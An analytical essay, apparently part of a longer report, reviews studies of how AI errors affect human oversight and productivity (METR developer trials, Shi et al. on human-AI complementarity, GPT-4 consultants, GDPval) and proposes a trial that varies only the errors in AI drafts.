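An average can stay almost the same while people correct far fewer of a model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether a model was lying or a robot's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale, and some used an assistant based on Google's Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer was used as the group's answer.

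| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet: items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini: items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On its own, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. People's accuracy on those items fell by 16.1 points, which lowered their overall score by 5.6 points. On the items Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which raised their overall score by 4.8 points. Together, these changes produce the small drop in the first row. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that the candidate answers hardly mattered.

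The lost corrections matter most when people are there to catch a model's mistakes. Someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the people working alone had it would score 78.0%. Choosing the same way between Sonnet and the people who saw its candidate answers, they would score only about 72%.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison is observational, because they collected the answers for each condition in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. People with AI may therefore have differed from those without it. A simple difference in ability can't explain the pattern, though, because less able people should have done worse on both kinds of item. The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual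 questions. The assistant couldn't search the web, and nobody knows how many of the people working without it did.

Mistakes in handling the data can reverse a result. At one stage, Shi and colleagues had accidentally included older answers in the group without AI, which gave it about seven answers per question on one dataset, compared with three in the other groups. Majority votes are more accurate when more people vote. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three people is right 65% of the time and the majority of seven is right 71% of the time. The extra answers therefore made the unassisted group look better than it was and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the answers from people without AI because they had typed them in an unexpected format. This accounted for most of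 the Gemini assistant's apparent advantage on that dataset.

### One trial, several headlines

The 19% slowdown comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost all of the 246 tasks they completed, a simulated coin flip had decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

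The AI's low reliability probably contributed to the 19% slowdown, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. But Becker and colleagues also found evidence for four other causes, including the developers' long familiarity with the projects. The trial doesn't show how much of the slowdown each cause explains, so the 19% figure doesn't measure the time lost to the AI's errors.

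Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's public data, then compared total hours on the same tasks and got 24%. The 19% comes from comparing geometric means, which give a proportional change on a short task as much weight as one on a long task. For example, suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.8, is about 1.10, so the typical task takes 10% longer. But the total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of 14%.

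In METR's data, the gap seems to come instead from the wider spread of times with AI, because a few very slow tasks raise a total more than they raise a geometric mean. Both figures include a correction, because the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Without that correction, total hours were 34% higher with AI.

It is even harder to tell from the data how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once, with or without AI. Suppose three tasks took 30, 50 and 70 minutes without AI, and three similar tasks took 40, 60 and 80 with it. AI may have added 10 minutes to every task. Or it may have cut a 50-minute task to 40 and a 70-minute task to 60, but turned a 30-minute task into an 80-minute one. The averages are the same in both cases, but AI helped with none of the tasks in the first and two of the three in the second. Using similar reasoning, Lijo calculates that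 AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks in the trial. The data are therefore consistent both with a tool that nearly always slows developers slightly and with one that usually saves time but occasionally causes a long delay.

The average is also uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. Becker and colleagues put the slowdown between 2% and 39%, but the range just includes zero when Lijo uses a method designed for small samples. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much the result of a repeat trial could differ. If effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat could find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

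### What people think they save

Before starting, the developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. The developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, so they mainly misjudged the AI's effect.

Surveys may therefore exaggerate the benefits. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. The two differ partly because people use AI for things that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported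 the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Tasks people won't do without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*, METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both figures could be due to chance, and METR considers them unreliable anyway.

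The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and others found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit.

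Records of ordinary use have the opposite bias, because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to AI. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sped up such tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13 for seven of METR's technical staff. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the real gain. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and the other half no faster, they finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast.

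These records also omit some of the damage done by earlier errors. If a lawyer stops using AI for contracts after it invents a clause, the records won't include the good drafts it could have written later. The lawyer's employer would see that the AI is seldom wrong on the tasks people still give it.

Choosing tasks by past results also distorts estimates. In an example from Lijo, an AI gets every kind of task right 80% of the time. A company tries it ten times on each kind and keeps the kinds with at least nine successes. About 38% of all the kinds pass by luck, and their average success rate in the test is 93%. In later use the rate will be 80%, and the company may wrongly conclude that the AI has got worse.

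### Faster work with more mistakes in it

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied management consultants who used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the model handled badly. Lijo reports these figures for it:

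| | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 with an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

On average, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. If only time had been recorded, GPT-4 would have appeared to help, and the overview of prompting would have appeared to increase the benefit. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 on this task made sense only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. The whole task took under 38 minutes without AI. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, but the published data can't show which.

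The figures for GDPval depend on what the clock includes. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one, and its drafts beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. The figure of 100 counts only the model's time. Even if no draft ever needed correcting, the time spent on review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. All of these figures except the 100 assume that the reviewer catches every error, so the true cost of unreliable drafts could be higher.

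Some errors surface only after a study has ended, or take up time that nobody recorded. Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent on their code after a colleague had reviewed it. According to Lijo, this averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The measure excluded the reviewers' own time, and it would also miss a security hole that an attacker finds a year later.

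### Errors that are more common in the laboratory

Researchers usually study models that are wrong often, because studying rare errors would require far more participants. In many of the experiments described earlier, the model was wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions, and in a few it was wrong on nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, and their most common reason for excluding a dataset was that models did too well on it. Lijo planted an error in 30% of the financial briefs that the AI reviewer checked, but the model that drafted such briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them.

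When errors are this common, people let more of them through than they would in most ordinary use. But people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as the annotators mentioned earlier did. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered images loosely modelled on baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

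Suppose that people checking AI drafts missed errors at the same rates, 7% in an experiment where half the drafts were wrong and 30% in an office where 1% were. They would miss 3.5 errors per 100 drafts in the experiment and 0.3 in the office, so the experiment's figure would be almost twelve times too high for the office. But a researcher who tried to correct for this by applying the experiment's 7% miss rate to the office would predict only 0.07 missed errors per 100 drafts, less than a quarter of the true number.

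The effect could be quite different in size for written drafts, because a reader can often work out which claims are likely to be wrong, while someone searching an image for a tool has fewer clues about where to look. People who see a model fail on every other question also soon become wary, so an experiment with such frequent errors may show a loss of trust that would take months to develop at work, or would never develop there.

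### What the combination is compared with

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The first comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to give its staff an AI, while the second matters more if the company is deciding whether staff should review the AI's decisions at all.

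The loss from combining people with AI was clearest when people had to choose between options. The combination did better when they had to create something, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could be due to chance. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

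The experiments they reviewed date from 2020 to mid-2023, but the problem has persisted with newer models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers scored 61.7%, while Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. The researchers also tested software rules for choosing between the people's answer and the model's, for example by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Shi and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict.

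### Models that change faster than the research

Dell'Acqua and colleagues first circulated their results on GPT-4 in 2023, but the journal version appeared in 2026, long after better models had replaced it. Coding agents spread quickly during 2025, so the developers in METR's two trials also used different tools. When a later study finds a larger benefit than an earlier one, the AI may have become more reliable, but the people and tasks have usually changed too.

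METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Since no participant worked without AI, the pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no AI, or how much time people lost to the models' mistakes.

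Leaving out a group that works without AI is understandable, because developers increasingly refuse to work without it. According to METR's survey report, trials that include such a group may also become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

### A trial that would isolate unreliability

Comparing people who have AI with people who don't can't show what unreliability costs, because AI also contributes speed and ideas. Comparing a good model with a worse one has a similar problem, since the two may also differ in style and speed. A cleaner trial would change only the errors. Researchers could collect an AI's drafts for a fixed set of tasks, have experts correct a copy of each one, and randomly assign workers to one of these groups:

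| Group | Drafts | What workers are told |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | As the AI wrote them | The AI's usual error rate |
| Secretly corrected | With all errors removed | The AI's usual error rate |
| Openly corrected | With all errors removed | That experts have corrected them |
| No AI | None | Nothing about AI |

The gap between the raw and secretly corrected groups would be the cost of the errors themselves, which includes repairs and the mistakes people miss. The gap between the secretly and openly corrected groups would be the cost of doubt, which includes the time people spend checking correct drafts and the good drafts they reject. Researchers could add the two gaps to get the whole cost of unreliability, even if nobody agreed to work without AI, because everyone in these groups has it. They would need the group without AI only to find out whether the AI is worth using despite its errors.

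Auditors would have to check all the work without knowing which group produced it, and recheck some of it months later. The researchers would also need to record how long people spend checking each week. Workers who never find an error in the secretly corrected drafts will probably relax, and the time lost to doubt would then shrink during the trial. To test whether people hold errors against an AI more than against a person, researchers could give another group the raw drafts labelled as a colleague's. That comparison would have to meet the conditions for fairness described earlier.

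Such a trial would have to be large. Lijo estimates that METR's first trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 25%, and that detecting one of 10% would take around 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers. Escaped errors are even harder to measure, because researchers would need about 2,300 finished tasks in each group to reliably tell a 2% error rate in finished work from a 1% rate. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of tasks needed, but people would then catch a larger share of errors than they do when errors are rare. Using several raw groups, with errors in 2%, 10% and 30% of drafts, would show how quickly detection gets worse as errors become rarer.

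The method suits drafts, reports and image descriptions that researchers can prepare in advance. It would be much harder to use with a chatbot or a coding agent, where each output depends on what the user has just said. An expert would have to correct every reply before the user saw it, and the delay would change how people work.
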